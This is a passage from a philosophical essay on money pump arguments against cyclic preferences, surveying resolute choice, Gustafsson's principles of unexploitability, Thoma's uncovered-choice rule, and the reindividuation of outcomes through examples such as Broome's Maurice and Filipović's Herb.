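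An agent can satisfy separability without forgetting anything. Separability means only that an opportunity that has gone can't make a choice right or wrong. Chess players may remember every move of a game, but the best next move depends on the current position. Past moves matter only where they affect what can still happen, as when a player who has moved the king can no longer castle. Similarly, the candidate may remember that the dean broke a promise last week and expect him to break another.

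The objection is stronger if it is about plans rather than memory. The candidate remembers deciding to keep contract A, and perhaps that decision is itself a reason to refuse C. Memory is necessary for this, and in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper argues that the idea of carrying out a commitment presupposes memory of an earlier plan. But memory is not sufficient, because someone could remember the plan and see no reason to follow it.

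### Resolute choice

In the 1980s, the philosopher Edward McClennen built a theory of resolute choice on the idea that plans give such reasons. A resolute agent follows a plan it has adopted even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Rabinowicz considered resolute choice as an alternative to backward induction at the end of his 2000 paper.

In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his 1990 book, McClennen describes an entrepreneur who offers, for a modest fee, to do something that the agent could do without help. An agent that relies on predictions of its own later choices will sometimes pay, even though acting for itself would leave it better off however events turn out. The dean in the Upfront Money Pump does much the same as this entrepreneur when he charges the candidate $20 to stop making offers that the candidate could refuse. McClennen faults the way such agents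 choose, whereas Gustafsson faults the preference cycle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains the reasoning that McClennen shares with the philosopher David Gauthier. They think a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating best serves their concerns, which isn't always the one that picks the best available action at each moment. Michael Bratman also thinks that plans can bind people against their current preferences, but he argues from regret. In his view, a rational planner considers how they will see matters at the end and, other things being equal, avoids changes of plan that they will then regret. This is good advice for someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement, but it is less helpful to someone choosing among the dean's contracts, because they will prefer another contract whichever one they end up with.

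### Gustafsson's case against it

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops sounding plausible once its defenders explain how it works. He finds six accounts of it in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money pump arguments.

On the simplest account, an agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. The candidate decides to keep A and then refuses C, although they still prefer C. Gustafsson replies that this refusal is irrational because an outcome already includes everything the agent cares about, so the preference for C is the candidate's judgment after taking everything into account.

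A defender could answer that the plan serves the candidate's ends, because without it they would have paid $20 or become an associate professor. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan but denies that it is a reason to follow the plan at the last offer. By then, abandoning the plan would lead to C, which the candidate prefers to A, rather than to either of those results.

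This reply is persuasive only to someone who already accepts decision-tree separability, the view that the candidate should consider nothing but what they can still get. McClennen rejects that view, and he can point out that people who reason as Gustafsson recommends lose $20, while resolute people don't.

The rule against choosing contrary to one's preferences has another problem. When all four results are on the desk, anyone with the cycle must break the rule whatever they choose. Gustafsson could say that this only confirms that cyclic preferences are irrational. But then the single choice at the desk would be enough to show that they are, and the argument wouldn't need a series of offers.

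On a different account, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. A candidate who now likes A best will gladly refuse C. Gustafsson says that in this case "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump ...", since the candidate had to give up the cycle to escape. He adds that if people can change their preferences by adopting a plan, doing so is another option and belongs in the decision tree. An exploiter could then attach a high enough cost to that option that the candidate would rather pay the $20.

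The point about giving up the cycle is hard to reject, because even a candidate who goes back to their old preferences as soon as the dean has left had to set them aside when they mattered. Bratman's more recent work comes close to this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now suggests that when rationality requires keeping to a plan, there may be rational pressure to change the preferences that conflict with it.

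Perhaps a plan could instead take away the agent's ability to depart from it. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his companions tie him to the mast. Gustafsson replies that adopting a plan doesn't take away this ability, and a candidate who has decided to refuse C can still accept it. A means of binding oneself, like Odysseus's rope, would be another option that the original series doesn't include.

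In everyday life, people do find ways to commit themselves to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions retirement accounts with a penalty for early withdrawal, and promises to a friend. These work by changing what the person can do later or the consequences of doing it. They don't show that the candidate would be rational to refuse C if free to take it.

Two more accounts assume that the agent cares about keeping to plans. In the first, the candidate keeps their ordinary preferences but also has a higher-order preference for honouring plans. Gustafsson replies that if this preference affects their choices, it belongs with everything else they care about, so descriptions of the outcomes should include whether they kept to the plan. The second account describes the outcomes this way. The candidate chooses between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and can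 prefer the former and refuse C without going against any preference. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to care about a past decision for its own sake once the reasons for it no longer apply. This dispute is about which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about, so the case against relying on plans alone doesn't settle it.

The mildest account requires an agent to follow its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. This could help someone like Abraham in John Broome's example, who cannot rank obeying God's command to sacrifice his son against saving his son. If Abraham sets out for the mountain and then turns back, he has damaged his son's trust for nothing. A plan could prevent this. But the account doesn't help the candidate, who definitely prefers C to A when the last offer comes.

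### Judging the whole series at once

In a discussion of Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well*, Thoma suggests that an agent with cyclic preferences could apply the uncovered-choice rule to everything it can reach over a whole series of choices. It would then be irrational for the agent to foreseeably end up with a covered option. Andreou also thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational, but to exclude bad results she relies on a second kind of judgment, such as that an outcome is good or terrible. Thoma argues that preferences alone are enough to exclude them in these cases.

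In the Upfront Money Pump, Thoma's rule works like self-regulation. The candidate must refuse A-minus and may then accept B, because nothing covers B. This doesn't conflict with decision-tree separability, since every outcome is still available at the first offer.

The conflict with separability appears in the standard pump once the candidate has made the two free swaps and holds B. They prefer A-minus to B, but A was available at the start, and A covers A-minus. Thoma's rule therefore requires them to keep B because they could once have had A for free, even though they no longer can.

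This means choosing against a preference, but Thoma argues that it is no worse than what the uncovered-choice rule already requires in a single choice. Someone who picks from all four results on the desk also has to take one even though they prefer another. The comparison is only partly fair, because the candidate at the desk has to go against some preference whichever result they pick, while a candidate who has B and is offered only A-minus could easily choose the one they prefer.

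Thoma's proposal is more attractive in the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000 with $10 million. If he follows his preference for the next setting every week, he will reach 1,000 in about nineteen years.

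The uncovered-choice rule excludes ending at setting 1,000 if the man's preferences are otherwise sensible. He prefers 1,000 to 999 and perhaps to a few more settings that feel equally terrible. But he prefers a setting with mild pain and a decent sum of money to all of those and to 1,000, so that setting covers 1,000. He therefore has to stop earlier, although on the day he stops he will prefer to take one more step.

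He may not even need a plan for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who imagine someone surfing the web during a break from writing an important memo. No single extra second of surfing will prevent this person from finishing the memo. They have to stop early enough to finish it, but they don't have to stop at a particular second or choose one in advance.

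### Can rationality apply to more than one moment?

Thoma thinks the only apparent obstacle to this way of dealing with money pumps is time-slice rationality, the view that all requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment. The philosopher Brian Hedden defended this view in a 2015 book. If Hedden is right, the man with the device may be foolish for some other reason, but he hasn't broken a rule about how his choices should fit together.

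Gustafsson gives a related argument. Suppose a series of choices is irrational, but none of the individual choices is, and neither are the agent's beliefs or preferences. Then the agent did nothing wrong at any moment. People can act only at particular moments, so it's hard to see how a rule against the series could guide anyone.

But a defender of Thoma's rule can say that the irrational choice is the one that completes the series, which in the standard pump is the choice to pay for A-minus. Gustafsson accepts that this answer is consistent with his principle that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. To reject it, he needs decision-tree separability, which implies that what the agent gave up earlier can't make the last choice irrational.

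Time-slice rationality can also be used against money pump arguments. Gustafsson reports that Hedden uses it to defend agents that get money pumped, by comparing such an agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Few people conclude that the players are irrational. Hedden suggests that the same person at different times can be in a similar position, where each choice is rational but the overall result is bad.

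Gustafsson replies that the two players want different things, while the candidate has the same preferences throughout. The candidate's later self also knows what the earlier one did, so the two should have no trouble cooperating. This would be a strong reply if the preferences were acyclic, because the earlier and later selves could then work towards the same favourite result, but with a cycle there is no favourite. The candidate agrees at every stage that C is better than A, that B is better than C and that A-minus is better than B, and these judgments lead them to pay.

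### Problems that reward keeping to a plan

Another argument against separability comes from problems in which people do better without it. The best known is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983). A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive in the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

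By the afternoon, the billionaire's offer will be in a part of the decision tree that you can no longer reach. Drinking the toxin will bring you only a day of illness, so if you accept separability, you know that you won't drink it. But then you probably can't form the intention tonight to drink it, and you get nothing. Resolute people can form the intention because they will go through with it, and a day of illness is minor compared with $1 million. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that if you did well to adopt the plan, it is rational to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers find this completely counterintuitive.

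An example by Derek Parfit suggests that an act is not always rational just because it is useful to be someone who would do it. A robber orders Moe to open his safe and threatens to shoot Moe's children if he refuses. Moe expects the robber to shoot them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on Moe, and the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. It was rational for Moe to take the drug, but the usefulness of his behaviour under its influence did not make that behaviour rational. Likewise, it may be useful to be someone who would drink the toxin even if drinking it is pointless.

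So these rewards don't refute separability as a principle of rationality. But an agent that often faces problems like the billionaire's has a practical reason to become good at keeping plans, even if its preferences contain no cycle. An agent with a cycle could use the same skill to refuse the dean's $20 offer and every later offer. Like self-regulation, this would weaken its reason to give up its cycle, though each time it used the skill it would have to turn down a contract it preferred.

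## What must the preferences be about for the argument to work?

The dean's candidate starts with contract A and ends with contract A and $20 less. Calling this a loss assumes that the candidate cares only about the contract and the money, not the trading itself. A candidate who enjoyed haggling with the dean might think it was worth the $20.

Preferences can be about the present state of the world (being in Chicago now), its state at a chosen future time (being in Chicago on New Year's Eve), or whole histories, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. An agent with cyclic preferences among momentary states may still have acyclic preferences among histories.

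A traveller might always want to move on from Chicago to New York, from New York to San Francisco, and from San Francisco back to Chicago. A contributor to the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay *a confusion about preference orderings* gives this example, and thinks such travel may be silly and wasteful but isn't illogical. If each flight costs the traveller $200 and is worth $300 to her, a year with n flights is worth 300n − 200n = 100n dollars to her overall. A year at home is worth nothing, a year with one round trip of three flights is worth $300, and a year with ten round trips is worth $3,000. She ranks whole histories by these totals, so her preferences among them can't form a cycle, even though she keeps paying to get back to where she started.

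### When is returning to A a loss?

Nostalgebraist begins with a strict rule that a state includes everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no further preferences about how or when it reaches a state. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and moves from A to C, then to B, and back to A. Under the rule, nothing that matters to it has changed. It could repeat this cycle 10,000 times and be no worse off than if it had stayed at A.

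If the agent also cares about money, the states have to include money. Paying a dollar a move, the agent goes from "A with $10" to "C with $9", then to "B with $8", and finally to "A with $7". It prefers the first state to the last, so it has lost something. But this would do no harm if the agent could turn "A with $7" back into "A with $10" whenever it liked. People can't create $3 at will, and nostalgebraist thinks this is so obvious that it is easy to forget it is an assumption. On this view, a money pump does harm partly because the world outside the agent doesn't let the agent return to its starting state.

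An agent that knows this about the world can see that the path ends at A with $7, and plan to stop earlier. Nostalgebraist is unsure where it should stop, and suggests that the real objection to cyclic preferences may be that they leave a planner with nothing definite to aim at. Choice rules for cycles partly answer this worry, since some of them exclude paying for A.

### Preferring a state and moving to it

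Planners often move to states they like less, even when their preferences contain no cycle. Someone at home with a toothache would rather stay there than sit in the dentist's chair, but would most like to be at home with a healthy tooth. They go to the dentist because they can't get the healthy tooth directly. If they only ever moved to states they preferred to their present one, they would never go, and would keep the toothache.

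"The agent prefers B to A" can therefore mean either that the agent would choose B over A if those were the only options and nothing happened afterwards, or that it would move from A to B, given everything it could do next. In the second sense, the patient prefers the dentist's chair while the surgery is open and home once it closes.

Nostalgebraist recommends using "prefers" only for a choice between states with nothing afterwards, and not for a choice of which state to continue from. Otherwise a person's preferences would change every time they thought of a clever new plan. Reinforcement learning, in which a computer system learns from rewards, already makes this distinction. It uses one function for how good a state is in itself and another for how good it is as a place to continue from, and it describes separately which moves are possible and what the agent does.

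According to nostalgebraist, money pump arguments confuse the two meanings. They assume that an agent that prefers C to A will move from A to C, but an agent that plans may not. An agent that cannot plan will lose its money. It would also keep its toothache, so the loss is due to its inability to plan rather than its cyclic preferences.

This is a good objection to the dean's original scheme, which only works on candidates who treat each trade as the last. It is much weaker against the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean offers A-minus, then B, then C, and stops as soon as the candidate accepts. At the last offer, the candidate has only two options and nothing happens afterwards, so they choose C because they prefer it in the sense nostalgebraist recommends. At the earlier offers they also plan ahead and compare final results, but they still pay. To avoid paying, they would have to stick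 to a plan that goes against their preference at the last offer, or care about something besides the contract and the money they leave with.

### A ticket for a red shirt

Some people who replied to nostalgebraist think the confusion disappears if preferences are about histories. Nostalgebraist is unconvinced, because nobody ever has to choose between two complete histories of their life, and someone could rank such histories in a nonsensical way without being inconsistent. Famous arguments about sequences of choices, including money pumps, would also lose their point.

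One contributor answers that people can sort histories into large groups and ignore most of the detail. Hardly anyone choosing between two histories in which they have $100 would prefer one because of the state the universe was in five billion years ago. A useful group might contain all the histories in which a man wears a red shirt next Monday and has $1,000.

The contributor imagines someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. Nobody is exploiting him, because each dollar gets him the shirt he wants to wear that day. But suppose that for next Monday he prefers red to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red. He has a ticket for a red shirt that day. He swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps the yellow ticket for a green one, and pays $1 to swap the green ticket for the red one he started with. If he cares only about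 which colour he wears on which day and about having more money, he has made himself worse off by his own standards.

The tickets matter because the trading ends before anything he cares about happens. The traveller gets three flights for her money, but he gets nothing from having briefly held a ticket for a yellow shirt. He could avoid this particular loss by foreseeing the swaps and stopping after the first. But he would still pay $1 if the seller used the upfront version, which starts with an offer to leave him alone for $1 and, if he refuses, continues with offers of a green ticket and then a yellow one.

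The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in his reply to nostalgebraist. He thinks the usual example of a circular preference should be about which state the world is in "at a particular future time T". He argues that if preferences can be about anything, saying that an agent has a utility function is trivial. He has in mind AI systems that care about the future state of the world and act skilfully to bring it about, which he considers likely and very dangerous. He adds that systems trained by reinforcement learning can work this way but often don't.

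Another contributor describes a diner who cares only about which pizza he eats and how much money he leaves with. He prefers mushroom to ham, olive to mushroom, and ham to olive, and he orders ham. The waiter then gives him a known number of chances to change his order for $1 each. The contributor thinks the diner will refuse until the last chance. That seems wrong if each chance only lets him switch to the pizza he prefers to his current one. With three chances, he is in the same position as the candidate when the dean repeats his offers, so he accepts all three and pays $3 to end up with the ham pizza he first ordered.

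Caring about histories doesn't rule out cycles either. The contributor with the shirts points out that an agent that enjoys going round in circles could still have cyclic preferences about what it will do during some future period. Suppose the traveller prefers a tour of the lakes next summer to a tour of the desert, the desert to the coast, and the coast to the lakes. Each tour is a stretch of history, not a momentary state, but a travel agent could still take her money by trading vouchers with her.

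This version of the argument has an extra premise, that the agent's choices during the series don't themselves affect which history it prefers. The contributor who states this premise thinks it is fairly safe to assume about people. It is probably true of most people buying shirts, but it is a claim about what they care about and doesn't follow merely from their having preferences.

### Maurice stays at home

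An agent can use this premise to escape the money pump. The candidate might say that they prefer A-minus to B, but prefer B to "A-minus when I could have kept A". They would then refuse the dean's first offer and end up with B without paying anything. The apparent cycle among contracts disappears because the candidate counts the same contract at the same price as two different outcomes.

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher John Broome and is described in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home instead. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

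Maurice's preferences look cyclic, but he has a sensible explanation. Staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without being one. He ranks the four outcomes as follows:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

This ranking has no cycle. Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home and a travel agent uses the upfront series on him. She first offers to go away for $1, then offers Rome, then mountaineering. If he reached the last offer, he would go mountaineering to avoid being a coward. So at the second offer he would choose Rome, and at the first he would pay the dollar to stay at home, as long as he doesn't think it cowardly to end the conversation before she offers mountaineering.

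If "staying at home" is a single outcome, Maurice has paid for something he could have kept for free. But if staying at home out of cowardice counts as a different outcome, he has bought something he couldn't have had for free, because staying at home without paying would have meant turning down the mountains. He makes the same trades and pays the same dollar in both cases, so whether the travel agent has exploited him depends only on how one counts the outcomes.

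Broome considers a simpler pump in which Maurice already has a mountaineering trip. He pays to exchange it for Rome, pays again to stay at home instead, and is then offered the mountains once more. That offer makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time and gets back the trip he started with. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, as if someone "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović replies that the trader has no secret knowledge and plays no trick beyond making offers. If acyclic preferences are supposed to protect people from being led in a circle, they should protect Maurice from this one. Broome's answer seems better when the argument concerns rationality, since Maurice buys back his original trip only because the last offer changed what staying at home would be. Filipović's is better when the argument concerns money, because Maurice loses money either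 way.

### Can any cycle be explained away?

Maurice's explanation is sensible, but the same method works for people with no sensible explanation. Suppose an agent attaches to every option a label for the alternative it turned down. Its cycle over A, B and C becomes:

- A rather than B ≻ B rather than A
- B rather than C ≻ C rather than B
- C rather than A ≻ A rather than C

There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one preference. In a cycle, each outcome is better than one neighbour and worse than another, so it appears in two preferences. These preferences therefore don't form a cycle, and labelling outcomes this way would remove a cycle of any length. An agent that can use such labels freely will satisfy acyclicity whatever it chooses. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, uses the example of a robot that only twitches to make a similar point about preferences over histories.

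Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who says he wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If Herb may count "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences are acyclic, as Maurice's are. Most people would say that Herb is confused and Maurice isn't, but acyclicity alone doesn't distinguish them.

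In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) uses this problem to criticise a view of rationality that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. In his account, Humeans believe that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and cycles are a standard example. Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable, because if people may prefer anything to anything, they may also care about any difference between outcomes, and then no combination of practical choices is ever ruled out. To rule any out, moderate Humeans would have to say that some differences are not worth caring about, which is the kind of judgment they wanted to avoid.

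The philosopher James Dreier tries to save the moderate position by asking about choices that Maurice could never face. If Maurice turns down the mountains, Rome can't have been his only alternative. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are acyclic; otherwise, they form a cycle. Acyclicity would then rule out some combinations of real and imagined preferences. Filipović objects that Herb could pass the same test, since he may well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen when he imagines it. Dreier's test shows that acyclicity has some content, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Herb.

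### Which differences may a rational agent care about?

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other because of how they differ. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. It treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires people to be indifferent between them.

The rule needs care with differences too small to notice. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste can tell one lump of sugar from three, but can't tell either from two. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump seems to be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three, which would be a contradiction. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three, since only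 the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

In Maurice's case, Gustafsson thinks it is rational to care about cowardice but not about which alternative was available. So "home when the only alternative is Rome" is the same outcome as "home without being a coward". This also lets us test Maurice with a real choice. Suppose he has just come back from a dangerous climb, and nobody, including Maurice, would think him a coward for spending the next weekend at home. If he still prefers mountaineering to staying home, he has a true cycle, because he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice. A trader could use the Upfront Money Pump on him.

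The rule also has to exclude the candidate's claim that A-minus is worse when they could have kept A. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about this missed option for its own sake. After two free swaps, the candidate holds B and can pay for A, but can no longer get A for free. The lost chance is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film, so it gives them no reason to prefer B.

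At the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate hasn't lost anything yet, so the comparison with a bad film fits less well. Gustafsson answers that they can already predict the loss. At the later offers they can no longer be exploited, so a wish to avoid exploitation gives them no reason to refuse C, or to refuse B one step earlier. So they know they won't end up with A for free. He concludes that they should treat A as a cost that will be sunk and compare only A-minus with B.

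This is consistent but demands a lot of the candidate, who must not care that they could have kept A, even though that same fact counts against their preferences in the argument. Gustafsson would say that the two judgments have different purposes, since one guides the candidate's choice and the other is about whether the preferences behind it are rational. That may be so, but it seems fairly ordinary to dislike paying for things you could have had for nothing, and no rule of consistency makes that dislike irrational.

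It is also hard to say which feelings make an outcome different. Following the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, Filipović changes Maurice's reason for preferring the mountains to home. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down a chance to climb one. If feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen should probably count as well, since it is also an unpleasant feeling about a rejected alternative. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that would spoil his evening.

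The candidate's case has the same difficulty. Suppose the candidate would feel ashamed for a week after paying the dean $20. Shame is unpleasant, as boredom in Rome is, and people ordinarily try to avoid unpleasant feelings. Gustafsson's argument is about people who care, for its own sake, whether they could have kept A. It doesn't obviously cover people who care about the shame. One could say that the shame itself is irrational, but that would be another judgment about what people should feel. If every avoidable payment caused enough shame to outweigh the candidate's preference for A over B, they would refuse the first offer and take B.

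Gustafsson admits that his restriction is substantive and goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The money pump argument therefore depends on a view about which preferences are reasonable, as well as on the agent's own preferences and the ordinary idea that it is foolish to pay for nothing. Someone who doesn't share that view can keep their cycle among contracts and deny that it is a cycle among outcomes.

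### Fine descriptions and coarse ones

Filipović thinks any way of counting outcomes will run into one of two problems. If the agent's own interests determine which differences count, almost any pattern of preferences will be acyclic, because whatever led the agent to rank an option differently in two comparisons is also a reason to count it as two outcomes. If something else determines which differences count, rationality is no longer just a matter of consistency. Two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, and one might be irrational only because that person lives where nobody thinks staying at home is cowardly.

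On the philosopher Hadrien Mamou's view, decision theory is used to test whether preferences are consistent, always assuming that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent. Some other theory must determine that description. This stops Maurice from switching to a more convenient description halfway through. But Herb can include his feelings about Fiat in the description from the start, so he still counts as rational. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that Mamou's solution also conflicts with money pumps, which need goods that people can trade. A trader can sell Maurice a ticket to Rome, but can't sell him "Rome when the alternative was home" separately from the choice that makes it true.

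In his later paper, Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely, as things people can choose and exchange regardless of what else is available. A stolen $100 can still differ from a $100 gift, because that difference doesn't depend on what the owner turned down. Money pumps work when outcomes are described this way, but so do the counterexamples, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic again. Filipović accepts this and concludes that transitivity is a requirement only in some kinds of situation. In others, he suggests that Maurice could reasonably take the first option he finds acceptable.

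That conclusion may concede more than necessary. The shirt buyer has cyclic preferences over coarse outcomes, but he cares only about the colour he wears and the money he keeps. The coarse description omits nothing he cares about, so he can't defend himself as Maurice does. A coarse description is a problem when it omits something the agent cares about, and we can often find out whether it does. We could ask Maurice whether he would still go climbing if nobody could call him a coward, or see whether Herb changes his mind when he looks at each share's expected return separately.

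How much this helps depends on which claim the money pump is meant to support. If the claim is that every agent with cyclic preferences is irrational, the argument has to show that no rational agent may care about the offers it has turned down in a way that removes the cycle. Gustafsson needs his substantive restriction to show this, because the fact that the shirt buyer happens not to care about those offers isn't enough. If the claim is only that acyclic preferences are a useful description of some system, or that the system will come to have them, a factual premise about what that system cares about is enough. An agent whose only goal is for the world to be a certain way next Monday satisfies that premise. But an agent can have a goal for Monday and also care about what it does before then, as Maurice would if he wanted a quiet weekend at home but not if it meant being a coward.

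## Why would being exploitable make a preference irrational?

Suppose the candidate cares only about the contract and the money, knows every offer in advance, and still pays the dean $20 to keep contract A. This shows how the candidate would act when offered these trades. Concluding that their preferences are irrational, even when no trades are on offer, requires a further premise, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. Some think that paying for what one could keep for free is irrational in itself, and that preferences which force someone to do it are irrational too. Others see the payment as a symptom of an inconsistency that the candidate would have even if nobody ever offered a trade. Still others think that acyclicity is part of what a preference is.

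### Two principles about paying for nothing

Gustafsson builds his argument on two principles. Under the Principle of Unexploitability, an agent that knows the whole series of offers and could walk away from all of them with some prospect X must not follow a plan that would leave it with a souring of X instead. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

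Applied to the Upfront Money Pump, the argument runs as follows:

1. Given the cycle, rationality requires the candidate to accept A-minus, because refusing it would lead to B.
2. Unexploitability forbids the candidate to accept A-minus, because they could have walked away with A.
3. The candidate therefore violates a requirement of rationality whatever they do.
4. By Preferential Invulnerability, the candidate's preferences are irrational, in the dean's office and everywhere else.

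None of the four steps assumes that cyclic preferences are harmful or that avoiding them is useful, so Gustafsson can set several objections aside even if they are correct. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may also have good effects, and Richard Pettigrew objected that people may think they are unlikely ever to meet an exploiter.

But if the lost $20 isn't what is wrong, Unexploitability needs other support. Gustafsson calls it the main assumption of money pump arguments and doesn't derive it from anything more basic. Its best support is probably the candidate's own preference for A over A-minus. Someone who gives up A for B at least gets $500 more in salary, while someone who pays to keep A gets nothing they couldn't have had for free. Even a defender of cycles can see this as a special kind of failure, and the uncovered-choice rule counts it as one, since it excludes A-minus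 but permits the three free contracts.

A broader principle, on which missing a sure gain is also a sign of irrationality, would count too many people as irrational. Suppose a trader makes someone an endless series of offers. Each time the person accepts, they get another dollar, and they may stop whenever they like and keep the money. If they never stop, they have to give it all back and pay a dollar more. Wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping one offer later. If it were irrational to miss a sure gain, then by Preferential Invulnerability it would be irrational to prefer more money to less. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. A person with foresight can always avoid exploitation in this case, for example by refusing the first offer.

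The narrower principle also has a weakness. People who satisfy expected utility theory and use foresight never pay an exploiter, so the principle never requires them to act differently. It conflicts with backward induction only for people like the candidate, whose rationality is in dispute. A defender of cyclic preferences can therefore say that the principle holds for people who will turn down the later offers but not for people who know they won't.

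### Paying because one will forget

Rabinowicz doubts that exploitable people must be irrational, and he supports this doubt by comparing cyclic preferences to violations of a principle called Reflection. This principle says that people's present confidence in something should match the confidence they expect to have later. Like cyclic preferences, violations of Reflection can expose someone to a sure loss, yet they are often reasonable.

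Suppose a woman ate porridge this morning and has a ticket that will pay $1 in two years if she did. In a year she will have forgotten what she ate and will be only 20 percent confident that it was porridge, so when a trader offers her 30 cents for the ticket, she will accept. Today the trader offers to leave her alone for 50 cents. She knows that she will sell the ticket next year if she refuses, so she pays, which leaves her with 50 cents overall instead of 30. Yet she could have kept the ticket for free by turning the trader down next year.

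Her situation has the same structure as the candidate's, but forgetting one's breakfast isn't irrational. A defender of Unexploitability could limit the principle to people who lose no information along the way. That limit would be sensible, but it needs a reason. If the reason is that a preference cycle is a fault in the agent's thinking and ordinary forgetting is not, then the cycle was already a fault before anyone paid, and the payment only revealed it.

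### An agent that never meets an exploiter

Gustafsson defends Preferential Invulnerability with the idea that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. Suppose two professors have the same cyclic preferences and reason equally well, but one works for the corrupt dean and the other works on a remote island where nobody has ever offered to exchange a contract or ever will. It would be odd to call the first professor irrational and the second rational when they differ only in their employer.

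That is a reason to judge both professors alike, but it doesn't tell us whether they are rational. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the professor on the island can conclude that the other one is rational too, and merely unlucky.

Gustafsson compares his idea with the debate about moral luck. In a standard example, two drivers are equally careless, but a child runs in front of only one of them. Many people think both drivers are equally at fault. But their driving is careless because it endangers others, and driving the same way on an empty test track wouldn't be careless. The professor on the island is like a driver on the test track. Since Gustafsson says the likelihood of meeting an exploiter is irrelevant, he can't appeal to danger. He needs a fault that the professor has however safe the island is.

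Preferential Invulnerability also assumes that people with rational preferences never face a dilemma in which every option is irrational. Andreou points out that without this assumption, proving that the candidate must do something irrational wouldn't show that their preferences are irrational. Similarly, someone may promise to help two friends move house, with good reason to expect different dates, and then learn that both are moving on Saturday. They have to break a promise, but it doesn't follow that they were wrong to make both. One could object that the candidate's trouble, unlike the clash of dates, comes from their own preferences, but it also depends on a dean who makes the right offers in the right order.

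For some cycles it isn't even clear that an exploiter is possible. Gustafsson discusses one from population ethics, the Mere-Addition Paradox. Many people prefer a large population with very good lives (A) to a much larger one whose lives are barely worth living (Z). They prefer Z to a third population (A+), which has the same people as Z. In A+, everyone from A lives as well as they did in A, and the very many others are slightly worse off than anyone in Z. And they prefer A+ to A, because the extra lives are worth living and adding them harms nobody.

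To pump someone with this cycle, an exploiter would have to be able to create the same extra people at different points in the series. On one view, that is impossible because each person could have come into existence only through the exact chain of causes that produced them. Gustafsson rejects this view. Nobody thinks people could die only in the way they actually will, and he sees no reason to treat the beginning of life differently from its end. He may well be right, but it would be surprising if the rationality of someone's views about population depended on a question like this. That is some evidence that exploitability isn't what makes a cycle irrational.

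### Is the payment only a symptom?

Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on gamblers who accept bets that are sure to lose. Lewis observed that sneaky bookmakers are rare and that one can refuse to deal with them. He thought the important point about such gamblers is that they have "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

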